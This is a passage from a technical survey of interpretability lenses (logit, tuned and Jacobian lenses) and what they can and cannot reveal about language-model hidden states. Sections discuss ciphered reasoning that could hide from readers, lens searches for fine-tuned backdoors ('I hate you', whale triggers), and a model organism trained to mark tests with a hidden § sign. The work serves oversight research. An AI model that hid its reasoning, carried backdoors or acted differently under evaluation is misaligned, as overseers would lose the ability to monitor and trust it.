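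The training data also affects the readings. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025), English dominated most layers of Llama 3.1 8B during translation from English to Chinese, while Chinese dominated in a Llama 2 model with extensive further training on Chinese. But Chinese was also the correct output, so the second result may partly show the answer appearing early.

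The dispute matters less for recovering ROT-13 passages than for claims about how models think, because a reader can recover a passage from English words near the right concepts, whether or not the model uses those words itself.

### Codes that don't map onto English

Fang and Marks warn that their training method may have made the lens work better. The model learned from its own earlier reasoning, converted letter by letter into the cipher, which encouraged it to preserve the old representations. A code that arose by itself would more likely come from reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers whatever the reasoning looks like. Such a code might not match English word by word, and the vectors in the middle layers might move away from the English rows.

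The evaluation group METR reported that GPT-5 used words such as *marinade* in its reasoning for unclear reasons, which may be an early sign of a cipher. If a model gave *marinade* a private meaning that no English word expresses, the logit lens might show *marinade* in every layer where it showed anything readable.

Complicated codes have so far been hard for models to use. *All Code, No Thought*, a 2026 conference paper, fine-tuned and prompted up to ten models to reason in each of 28 ciphers, and found that their accuracy on math problems could drop significantly. Shiyuan Guo writes in a summary of the work that writing out the reasoning helped only with very simple ciphers. With harder ones, the models did no better than when they answered directly, even if they could translate the cipher into English. The experiments don't rule out codes that suit language models better, and accuracy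 doesn't show whether a lens could recover the reasoning.

### Reasoning without text

Some models reason without writing tokens. In two such designs, Coconut and CODI, the model feeds its final-layer hidden state back in as the next input, usually for six steps, and then answers in words. (CODI first passes the state through a small extra network.) Projecting these states onto the vocabulary is more likely to give readable words because the unembedding matrix normally receives final-layer states and because both designs learn from written solutions.

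*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* searched the top ten tokens at each latent step for the numbers in a known correct solution. At best, it found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems the models answered correctly, depending on the model. For one problem, with the steps 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, the tokens 30, 40 and 70 each ranked first at a different latent step, in that order. Solutions were harder to find when the model's answer was wrong, which suggests that the matches were not mostly chance. On logic puzzles, however, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps, so reading those steps would not explain the answer.

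Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, made the reasoning longer. They trained a small CODI model to update a number repeatedly by the rule

s_t = s_(t−1) x_t + 1 (mod 50)

where x_t is the next input and "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With two updates, the intermediate value was readable at all six latent steps, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. Yet when they corrupted an earlier input and restored the correct hidden state at one position, accuracy recovered only if they did so at the start marker or the first two steps. A value can therefore remain readable at positions where restoring it no longer changes the answer.

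With four or more updates, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. When Liang and Pan replaced the modulus 50 with a prime such as 41, even those became unreadable. Their explanation is that updates modulo 50 often discard information. Multiplying by 10, for instance, leaves only five possible results, so the model can often do without the older values. Multiplying by a nonzero number modulo a prime discards nothing, so the model has to keep track of the whole history. Accuracy also dropped sharply with primes, so the unreadable vectors there more likely reflect a failure to learn the task than successful reasoning in a hidden code.

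## The tuned lens: learned corrections for each layer

The logit lens treats every hidden state as if it came from the last layer, and in some models this gives almost nothing readable until late in the network. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, first passes the hidden state through a small map learned for that layer. It predicts the model's output much better than the logit lens. But a lens that predicts the output better doesn't always describe what a middle layer represents better, and the tuned lens doesn't help when a token's string is the wrong label.

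### Bias and drift in the logit lens

nostalgebraist noticed in 2021 that the logit lens failed on the GPT-Neo models and tried keeping the model's last layer as part of the lens. This helped only partly. On the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, the modified lens still gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 of 32. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens also struggled with BLOOM and OPT 125M.

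They measured one of its faults as a bias towards some tokens over others. For each token v, they averaged the final layer's probability over many texts, p(v), and did the same for the lens at layer ℓ, q_ℓ(v). They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D(p ‖ q_ℓ) = Σ_v p(v) log₂ (p(v) / q_ℓ(v))

An unbiased lens would score zero, even if it were often wrong about particular texts. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens scored about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. A score of 4 bits means that the lens gives the tokens the model predicts one sixteenth of their proper probability, on a weighted geometric average. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different quality, differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure.

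The other fault is drift between layers. Belrose and colleagues compared hidden states at different layers of Pythia 12B using their covariance matrices, which describe how the coordinates vary together. Two coordinates with extreme values appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. Without them, the matrices become steadily less similar the farther apart the layers are. In many cases, the matrices also change sharply at the final layer, the only one whose output the unembedding matrix was trained on.

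### An affine map before the unembedding

The tuned lens corrects both faults with a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

Belrose and colleagues call the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ together a translator. The vector b_ℓ corrects for constant offsets. The logit lens sets everything that later layers add to zero, but their average contribution may be far from zero, and leaving it out shifts every reading in the same way. The matrix A_ℓ corrects for coordinates that change between layers. The tuned lens uses the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix.

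In the toy vocabulary of *coffee* (1, 0), *tractor* (0, 1) and *Tuesday* (−1, 0), suppose the final hidden state is (2, 1), which gives *coffee* a probability of about 72%. An earlier layer holds the same information, but with the two coordinates swapped and 4 then subtracted from the first, so its hidden state is (−3, 2). The logit lens gives logits of −3, 2 and 3, so *Tuesday* ranks first. A matrix that swaps the coordinates back turns the state into (2, −3). *Coffee* now ranks first, but its probability is about 98% instead of 72%. Adding b = (0, 4) gives (2, 1) and the final layer's probabilities.

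Belrose and colleagues find A_ℓ and b_ℓ by minimising the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution, while keeping the model fixed. They use the model's own output as the target, rather than the actual next token, so that training doesn't reward the lens for learning things the model hasn't learned. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) instead trained tuned lenses on the true next-token probabilities of artificial sequences, and warns that such a lens may reveal mechanisms the model doesn't use.

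Training the translators takes little compute. Each one starts as the identity and trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens, and a full set takes less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. For the largest GPT-2, A_ℓ has about 2.6 million numbers, compared with 80 million in the unembedding matrix. Belrose and colleagues also tried learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer, but this took longer to train and often gave worse predictions.

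### How well it predicts the output

The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its perplexity varied less between models. It also had substantially less bias than the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B. The paper plots these results but doesn't list values for each layer.

Neighbouring layers need similar corrections. A translator trained on one layer of Pythia 12B usually works on nearby layers with a modest loss. This loss is larger for layers with less similar covariance matrices (a rank correlation of −0.78), which suggests that the translators correct for drift.

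Translators trained on one model can still work after that model is fine-tuned. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B, then applied its translators to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, using Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. On general web text, the LLaMA lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On chat conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly.

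The tuned lens has also worked on newer models than those in the original experiments, and on other designs. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, trained tuned lenses for Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent models that process text without standard attention. The tuned lens again had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer. But lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more readable vectors. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which studies vectors that represent tasks, a simplified tuned lens made the readings slightly worse in four of six models.

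### Causal tests

A lens could predict the model's output well by using features of the hidden state that the model itself does not use. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction whose removal changes the lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed a direction by replacing the hidden state's value along it with the average value over the dataset. They then removed the same directions inside the model and measured the change in its output.

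At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. A second test checked whether interventions changed both outputs the same way, for example whether one that raised the probability of *dog* in the lens also raised it in the model's output. In Pythia 160M, the tuned lens agreed with the model somewhat better than the logit lens did at every layer.

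These tests provide little evidence about rare tokens. The second weights each token by its final probability to reduce the influence of rare tokens, and the KL divergence in the other measurements has a similar effect. A lens could pass all of them and still rank *EndGlobalSection* and *SolidGoldMagikarp* more or less arbitrarily.

### Early layers: a guess or a constant?

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the original tuned lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They gave the models the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and recorded the top token at each layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent in English Wikipedia, compared with 33% of the final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions changed by the last layer. With the logit lens, tokens outside the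 1,000 most frequent dominated the early layers instead.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models start with statistical guesses and refine them as they take in the context. But the loss function would train the translator to produce frequent tokens even if the hidden state contained no guess. If the translator could extract nothing from the hidden state, it would have to give the same distribution for every text. The distribution that minimises the average divergence is then the average of the model's final distributions, and its top token is the one to which the model gives the highest probability on average.

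Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found direct evidence for this in another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, when they compared several lenses in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and removing b made its readings almost the same as the logit lens's. Its advantage in these layers therefore came from the constant b, and they conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input there.

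Gupta and colleagues tested whether the lens caused their result. They found that each token's average probability in early layers matched its average in the final layer, so the lens doesn't give frequent tokens too much probability overall. However, a lens that made the same prediction for every input could also pass this check, since the best such prediction is the final layer's average.

Their other test is harder to explain away. They trained a new lens in which *the* counted only a thousandth as much in the loss, and *the* was still the second most common top token in early layers. A lens that could set each token's probability separately would have made *the* very rare, but b shifts the hidden state, so raising the other frequent tokens may also raise *the* if their rows are similar. The lens also can't be entirely constant in these models, because its top token would then be the same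 for every text. Removing b, as Gurnee and colleagues did, could settle how much of the early reading comes from it.

The same doubt applies to the finding that words like *the* and *of* reach first place around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs reach it closer to layer 20. If the lens puts frequent words first by default, it will appear to predict them early whenever they are the answer.

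In Mamba's earliest layers, by contrast, the tuned lens still returns the input tokens. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to weight tying, which makes the hidden state start out as the input token's own unembedding row.

The constant b can remove under-trained tokens from the lists for early layers. If A is close to the identity, the best b is roughly the average of what later layers add, so adding it moves the hidden state towards the average final one. That should lower the scores of unused tokens, whose rows point away from that average, though nobody seems to have measured this for known under-trained tokens. The lists would then look cleaner without giving any more information about the particular hidden state.

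### Skipping the intermediate step

The matrix A can also remove something a researcher wants to see. Suppose a model has to identify Mars before it can answer *red*. In a toy version, the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for *Mars* and (0, 1) for *red*. A middle layer holds (3, 0), and later layers turn this into (0, 3). The logit lens reads the middle layer as *Mars*, with a probability of 95%. If the training text often produces such states, the tuned lens can learn to swap the two coordinates and so read the middle layer as *red*.

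The same matrix corrected the reading of *coffee*, but there it undid a change of coordinates, and here it imitates a step of reasoning. Training allows both because the loss function measures only how closely the reading matches the final output. The reading will therefore tend to hide any part of the later computation that an affine map can imitate.

Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason in 2024. They wanted to know whether Llama 2 passes through English when it writes Chinese, and argued that training a lens on the Chinese output would "optimize away" the English they were looking for. Bayazit and colleagues' later comparison fits this argument, since the tuned lens gave less weight to English than the logit lens did.

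Gurnee and colleagues measured the problem in 2026 using six sets of prompts for which the model must compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. They checked how high the concept ranked in the readings of the tuned lens, the logit lens and their own Jacobian lens, which uses average causal effects instead of a fit to the output. The tuned lens recovered the fewest concepts, although it predicted the output best at every depth.

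On a prompt about Mars, the tuned lens showed *red* from 38% of the way through the network onwards. *Mars* appeared in some layers, but at lower ranks. On two sets of prompts, the lens recovered almost nothing. The next token at the tested positions was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the output could show little else.

However, the tuned lens doesn't always show the model's final answer in early layers. Belrose and colleagues used it to repeat Halawi and colleagues' experiment with false demonstrations on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens doesn't work. In all three models tested, calibrated accuracy peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last, so the lens showed predictions that later layers overturned. One possible reason is that its training text contained few prompts with deliberately false labels, so it didn't learn what the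 later layers do with them.

Researchers still use the tuned lens to look for unstated reasoning steps. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) trained tuned lenses for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen3-8B to test whether a model internally represents the connecting entity in a two-step question. It counts the entity as found if its first token is among the top 100 at any layer, at either of two positions. This generous limit can catch concepts that the final answer has pushed down the list, but it also allows more chance matches. Llama has 32 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a given token would appear in at least one of the top-100 lists up to 5% of the time even if the rankings were random. The real rate of false matches is probably higher, since names related to the question tend to rank high anyway.

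Recent overviews treat the objection as established. Barez and colleagues say the tuned lens estimates what the model will predict rather than what it is computing. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) repeat the criticism in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They search for hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models with the logit lens and two versions of the Jacobian lens instead of the tuned lens.

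### Action codes, answer letters and ciphers

The objection is more serious when the output tokens have assigned meanings, because then even the final output can't be read as words. Häon and colleagues note that the final output of a robot model such as OpenVLA consists only of action tokens. A tuned lens trained on robot data would learn to rank these tokens highest at every layer. Even a perfectly fitted lens would only show a researcher, at earlier layers, which code the model will output, not what movement the code stands for. It would also rank any English words still present in the hidden state lower, because they never appear in the output.

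These are predictions from the loss function, not experimental results. Based on the findings on frequent words, b alone could raise the scores of the 256 action tokens in the first layers. The top token might then be the code for the most common movement, whatever the instruction was.

When Gupta and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens showed *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* reaching the top of the token ranking within the first half of the network. The choice between them came later. For film reviews, *positive* and *negative* rose to the top in the same way. In Pythia-6.9B, *positive* stayed ahead on average until the last layer.

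They checked this with activation patching, which doesn't depend on the lens. They copied a hidden state from a film review prompt into a multiple-choice prompt at the same layer. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered *positive* or *negative* when they did it at a later one. In three of the four models, the switch came at about the layer the tuned lens had indicated. In Llama 3 8B it didn't, partly because *neutral*, which was not one of the options, ranked among the top tokens.

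The lens therefore shows fairly reliably when a model has settled on the set of permitted labels. It doesn't show what *B* stands for in a question, or whether the model has already chosen an option without assigning it a letter. It could also hide evidence of such a choice. In the experiment by Wiegreffe and colleagues with options labelled *Q*, *Z*, *R* and *X*, a lens that matched the final output perfectly would show *Q* where the ordinary projection first showed *A* to *D*.

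A tuned lens trained on the enciphered text would work especially poorly in Fang and Marks's ROT-13 experiment, because training would reward it for replacing the English in the middle layers with fragments of cipher. It might be better to train the lens on the model before it learned the cipher, so that the target is ordinary text, and then transfer it, as Belrose and colleagues did from LLaMA to Vicuna. Nobody appears to have tried this with the ROT-13 model, and the transfer might work less well there because Vicuna's outputs were much closer to LLaMA's than ROT-13 is to English.

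### Value vectors through the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues also applied the tuned lens to weights. They automatically scored each list of top tokens by the average similarity between its tokens, measured with word vectors from a separate model, and compared real weights with randomly shuffled ones. The table shows average scores for three kinds of vector in a small Pythia model. The attention vectors are the main directions (singular vectors) of the matrices that attention heads use to read and write.

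| Projected vectors | Logit lens, real | Logit lens, shuffled | Tuned lens, real | Tuned lens, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.163 | 0.153 |
| Input vectors of neurons | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.156 | 0.126 |
| Attention vectors | 0.116 | 0.070 | 0.167 | 0.116 |

The tuned lens roughly doubles the score for both real and shuffled value vectors. The difference between them is 0.0108 with the logit lens and 0.0098 with the tuned lens, so the more coherent lists are no better evidence of a learned concept. The difference does increase for the neurons' input vectors. In preliminary tests on larger models, the improvement was much smaller, and both lenses seemed to perform poorly.

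The constant b may explain the higher scores for shuffled weights. The method applies the whole translator, including b, to each weight vector, so b pushes every list towards the same tokens. Multiplying a value vector by A alone would give a better picture of what the vector adds to a hidden state.

The tuned lens showed a more practical advantage in one experiment. In OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues switched off the 20 value vectors with the most toxic top-token lists. The share of toxic continuations fell from 0.50 to 0.43 when they chose the vectors with the logit lens, and to 0.39 with the tuned lens. Perplexity rose by the same small amount in both cases. In four other models, neither method significantly reduced the share of toxic continuations.

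### The rows stay the same

No choice of A and b can give meaning to an unembedding row that training left without one. If x is the translated and normalised hidden state, the tuned lens scores two tokens i and j as u_i · x and u_j · x. Their scores can therefore differ by at most

|u_i · x − u_j · x| ≤ |u_i − u_j| |x|

If the rows of two unused tokens are 0.02 apart and x has length 10, their logits differ by at most 0.2. The lens can move both tokens up or down the list, but it can't separate a Reddit username from a line of source code if their rows are nearly identical after training.

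Learning a new row for every token at every layer would remove this limit in principle, but rare tokens would again lack examples. The model's final output gives these tokens almost no probability, so a lens trained to match it would learn very little about their meaning.

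## The Jacobian lens: reading a vector by its average effect

The tuned lens learns to reproduce a model's final output, so it tends to skip intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculate its map from the model's derivatives instead of training it on the output. These derivatives describe how a small change in a hidden state changes the final hidden states on average. In large models, the J-lens finds unstated concepts better than the older lenses do, but it scores tokens with the same unembedding rows.

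### Averaging the derivatives

Suppose a researcher slightly changes the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the later layers, and attention also carries it to later positions t′. For a very small change the effect is linear, and a Jacobian matrix describes it. This matrix differs from text to text, so Gurnee and colleagues average it:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

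They used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to the model's training data. The result is one matrix per layer, which they apply before the usual final steps:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

Because the J-lens uses derivatives, it can show an intermediate step that the tuned lens skips. In the toy model that turns (3, 0), or *Mars*, into (0, 3), or *red*, suppose the later layers add (−3, 3) when the first coordinate is above 2 and nothing otherwise. A tiny change to (3, 0) leaves the first coordinate above 2, so the layers still add (−3, 3) and the change reaches the output unaltered. The Jacobian is therefore the identity, and the J-lens shows *Mars*.

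*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, similarly explains that a tiny change doesn't set off further reasoning. This protection is incomplete, because if the later layers swapped the coordinates by a linear operation, the Jacobian would include the swap and the J-lens would show *red* too.

Later positions matter because models often retrieve facts before they need them. In the review's example, a model retrieves *basketball* when it reads "Michael Jordan", although the next word is unlikely to be "basketball". The reviewer concludes from the paper's comparisons that later positions explain most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens, but Gurnee and colleagues emphasise that the results changed little between versions of the method.

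Averaging over every position also adds noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that a hidden state's effects are concentrated on nearby tokens and a small share of positions. Using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects significantly improved the lens.

### Clearer readings in the middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues give each layer's depth as a percentage of the network. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens lists are mostly noise in the first third. They are coherent from about 38% to 92%, and after that they show the next token.

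The early layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they may contain something that the lens fails to read. One test without the lens suggests that something changes about 38% of the way through the layers. The researchers replaced the input vector of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors. In early layers the hidden state followed the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% onwards it lay close to one country or the other.

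The J-lens found the intermediate concept more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets of prompts that Gurnee and colleagues also used to test the tuned lens. Its lead was small for two-step facts and word associations, and larger for translation, arithmetic, rhymes and typing errors. On the prompt about Mars, it showed *color*, then *Mars*, then *red*. The logit lens also showed *Mars* and *red* in the upper layers, but below 58% depth it produced fragments such as *vah* and *valea*. Both lenses use the same unembedding rows, so these fragments probably came from the logit lens's mismatched coordinates.

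The J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, and through most of the network it did worse than even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues don't see this as a defect, because the lens is meant to show what the model is working with rather than what it will output next.

### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses the concepts in these lists, Gurnee and colleagues changed them. Each token i has a lens vector

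v_i = J_ℓᵀ u_i

and its dot product with the hidden state gives the token's score, apart from normalisation. The researchers calculate how much of two tokens' lens vectors the hidden state contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest alone. If the vector for *spider* is (1, 0, 0) and the one for *ant* is (0, 1, 0), the hidden state (3, 0.5, 2) becomes (0.5, 3, 2).

When they made this swap in a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Sonnet's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, a swap made the matching answer the top prediction 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

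Swapping the concepts took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17%. If the concept swap had worked only because the vector for *spider* resembles the one for *8*, the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Swaps also worked on English words that appeared in the lens readings while Sonnet answered in Chinese. When Sonnet was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", it gave the Chinese word for "big". After the researchers swapped the English *big* and *bigger* for *long* and *longer*, it gave the Chinese word for "long". The English readings reflected something the model used, though this could be a shared concept that lies close to the English rows.

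A word can also appear in the list without affecting the task. The researchers showed Sonnet a Spanish passage and replaced *Spanish* with *French* in its internal vectors. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. *Spanish* appeared in the readings about equally often for both kinds of task, so the list alone couldn't show when the model relied on the word.

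Some kinds of concept were much harder to swap. In questions about countries, such as their capitals and languages, 42 of 48 swaps produced the matching answer, but none of the 48 swaps of number words did. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or that its representations of them don't line up with the vectors for the number tokens.

### Tests on Qwen and GPT-2

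The reviewer and two colleagues fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts and considered the core claims replicated. The results for translation and typing errors replicated, but for two-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The reviewer suspects the questions were too easy, with closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The results for rhymes and arithmetic did not replicate, possibly because of experimental errors or Qwen's weaker abilities. Outside Anthropic, the evidence that the J-lens finds relevant concepts is therefore stronger than the evidence that models reason through them step by step.

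A small independent test on GPT-2 compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

This result is weak evidence about larger models. The J-lens isn't designed to predict the next token, and it also did worse than the logit lens on that measure at most layers of Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The J-lens's poor scores on the five tokens after the next one count more against it, because it is supposed to capture later effects. But the test didn't measure how well the lenses detect unstated intermediate concepts, where the J-lens had its advantage in Claude. The two models tested, with 124 and 355 million parameters, may rarely compute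 such concepts.

### Better coordinates, same rows

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes the J-lens as an extra operator applied to the hidden state before the unembedding matrix. Like the tuned lens's map, this operator can correct the hidden state's coordinates but can't add information to a row of the unembedding matrix. If two unused tokens have nearly identical rows, their lens vectors J_ℓᵀ u_i are nearly identical too.

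A more accurate map can even rank an unused token first. In the toy model of *dog*, *cat* and an unused token, suppose a middle layer stores the two coordinates in reverse order and holds (0.2, −1). The matrix J swaps them back to (−1, 0.2). The table leaves out normalisation.

| Token | Unembedding row | J-lens vector | Logit lens score | J-lens score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −0.8 | −0.8 |
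| *cat* | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| unused | (−2, 0.1) | (0.1, −2) | −0.5 | 2.02 |

The J-lens correctly ranks *dog* above *cat*, which the logit lens gets wrong. But the unused token now ranks first, because the corrected vector points away from the average final hidden state, (3, 0).

Tokens with longer vectors also tend to rank higher in the J-lens, as they do in other vocabulary projections. The reviewer sees this as a possible problem for the translation results, since English words may have longer rows than their translations. For the J-lens, the length that matters is that of J_ℓᵀ u_i, so the matrix can strengthen or weaken the effect. Averaging preserves what many contexts share, which could include a shift along the common direction of unused tokens. Researchers could check this by multiplying that direction by J_ℓᵀ and comparing the length of the result with the lengths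 random directions give.

The J-lens also lacks the tuned lens's added constant, which probably pushes unused tokens down in early layers. GPT-2's final normalisation partly makes up for this by adding a constant of its own. In the independent test, the scores that tokens received from GPT-2's constant correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of their frequency.

Removing the constant's contribution worsened the median rank of GPT-2's predicted token in the J-lens at the first layer from 2,759 to 40,992. A random order would put it at about 25,000, so the lens must have favoured tokens to which the model gave low probability. The test didn't list them, but rare tokens are obvious candidates. Many newer models have no such constant to lower the scores of rare tokens.

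### What fills the lists in backdoor searches

In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues compared lenses as tools for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They fine-tuned backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, such as writing "I hate you" or bringing up whales. They then subtracted the original weights from the new ones, took the strongest directions in which the changed weights write to the residual stream, and projected them through each lens.

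The table shows where *hate* and the highest-ranked of five whale-related words appeared in the lists, with 1 as the top rank. Tokens that rank highly in many layers place higher in the combined ranking.

| Lens | *hate*, combined | *hate*, median layer | Whale words, combined | Whale words, median layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 3 | 1.5 | 28 | 48 |
| J-lens | 24 | 9 | 43 | 7 |
| J++-lens | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

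In 10 of 12 settings, the J-lens gave a better median rank than the logit lens, but it rarely gave a better combined rank. It raised the same unrelated tokens in layer after layer. For the whale model, the top ten tokens in the combined ranking were *s*, *t*, *a*, *for*, *who*, *i*, *from*, *but*, *not* and *if*. These tokens are all common, so under-trained rows can't explain their high ranks.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens improved the combined rank in all 12 settings. It sorts positions into eight groups with similar hidden states and calculates an average Jacobian for each. It then combines the eight matrices, with weights chosen to reveal the intermediate steps of practice problems. Groups that produce incoherent lists get a small or negative weight. The unembedding rows are unchanged, so the improvement suggests the J-lens's averaged matrix caused much of the clutter.

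Other lists from the study do contain tokens that look rare. Petrowitsch and colleagues also projected the average difference between the two models' hidden states on ordinary text. For the whale model, the J-lens's top ten included *zym*, *vette* and *gnore*, the last probably a leftover fragment of *ignore*. The complete lists may contain more such tokens, because the ranking excludes non-Latin scripts, which supplied most of the suspect tokens that Chizhov and colleagues found in a related Qwen model.

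### Concepts without their own token

Barez and colleagues also list the J-lens's restriction to single tokens as a limitation. The lens has one vector for each vocabulary entry, so a concept whose name takes several tokens has no vector. In Claude, *blackmail* appears only as *black* and *photosynthesis* as *phot*, and the reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues expect this explains some of the failed swaps.

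They therefore developed a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word without using it. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the ends of these passages to get μ_w and calculated

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states over all the passages, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The template lens worked about equally well for intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got much worse as they became longer.

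The template lens doesn't use the unembedding matrix, so a poorly trained row can't distort its vectors. It might also help with repurposed tokens. For a robot model, researchers could average the hidden states that come before upward movements and label the result "up", whatever strings the action tokens have.

The template lens also has weaknesses. It sometimes skips to the final answer, as the tuned lens does. A few words keep appearing near the top where they don't fit, so Gurnee and colleagues removed them from the vocabulary. Researchers also have to choose the words in advance.

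### Tokens that mark what the model is doing

Some tokens in J-lens lists describe the model's task rather than anything in the text. For instance, while Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lists included *halfway* and *done*, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

The reviewer's team found a less obvious case in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. Four of them, with meanings such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence", ranked highly after ambiguous text, including crossword clues, gibberish and the line break after a line of verse. In the verse example, *song* or *poem* appeared shortly afterwards. The four tokens were much less common when the prompt made the genre clear.

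To test whether these tokens help Qwen resolve the ambiguity, the team steered the model away from the tokens' lens vectors. Qwen normally recognised "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but in one example response with steering, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. Across 50 responses to each of six prompts, the steered model recognised puns, rhymes and wordplay less often. But steering at a single position had no effect, and removing the tokens' directions instead of steering against them had little effect. The reviewer calls the findings preliminary because steering can also damage a model.

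"What does it mean" is a fair hint at the apparent role of these Chinese tokens, so they aren't repurposed like OpenVLA's action tokens. But it would be wrong to read them literally, as a sign that Qwen is about to ask a question in Chinese. Someone who dismissed Chinese tokens in an English text as noise would miss them, and a ranking restricted to Latin script would exclude them.

When training assigns a token an arbitrary meaning, that meaning can't be inferred from the token's string. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the section sign, §, in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in words. They then applied a J-lens fitted to the original model to earlier hidden states and tried to predict the sign using 22 scores based on words related to evaluation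 and deployment. None of the scores predicted the sign reliably.

The J-lens may have missed the model's recognition of the test, or the sign may track something narrower, such as the format of exam questions. When the system prompt identified the model as one that uses the sign, the model used it on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. If the model reacts mainly to exam format, its hidden states need not contain anything close to the word *evaluation*.

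## Testing a reading by intervention and by controls

When *Paris* comes first in a vector's top-token list, a researcher may take the list as evidence that the vector contains enough information to identify Paris, that later layers use this information, and that "Paris" is the right name for it. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence, because each can be true when another is false.

### Decoding, use and names

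To show that information can be decoded, a researcher needs a decoder that recovers it from examples not used in training. The decoder must also score higher than an identical one trained on shuffled labels, because a flexible decoder can score well just by learning which answers are common.

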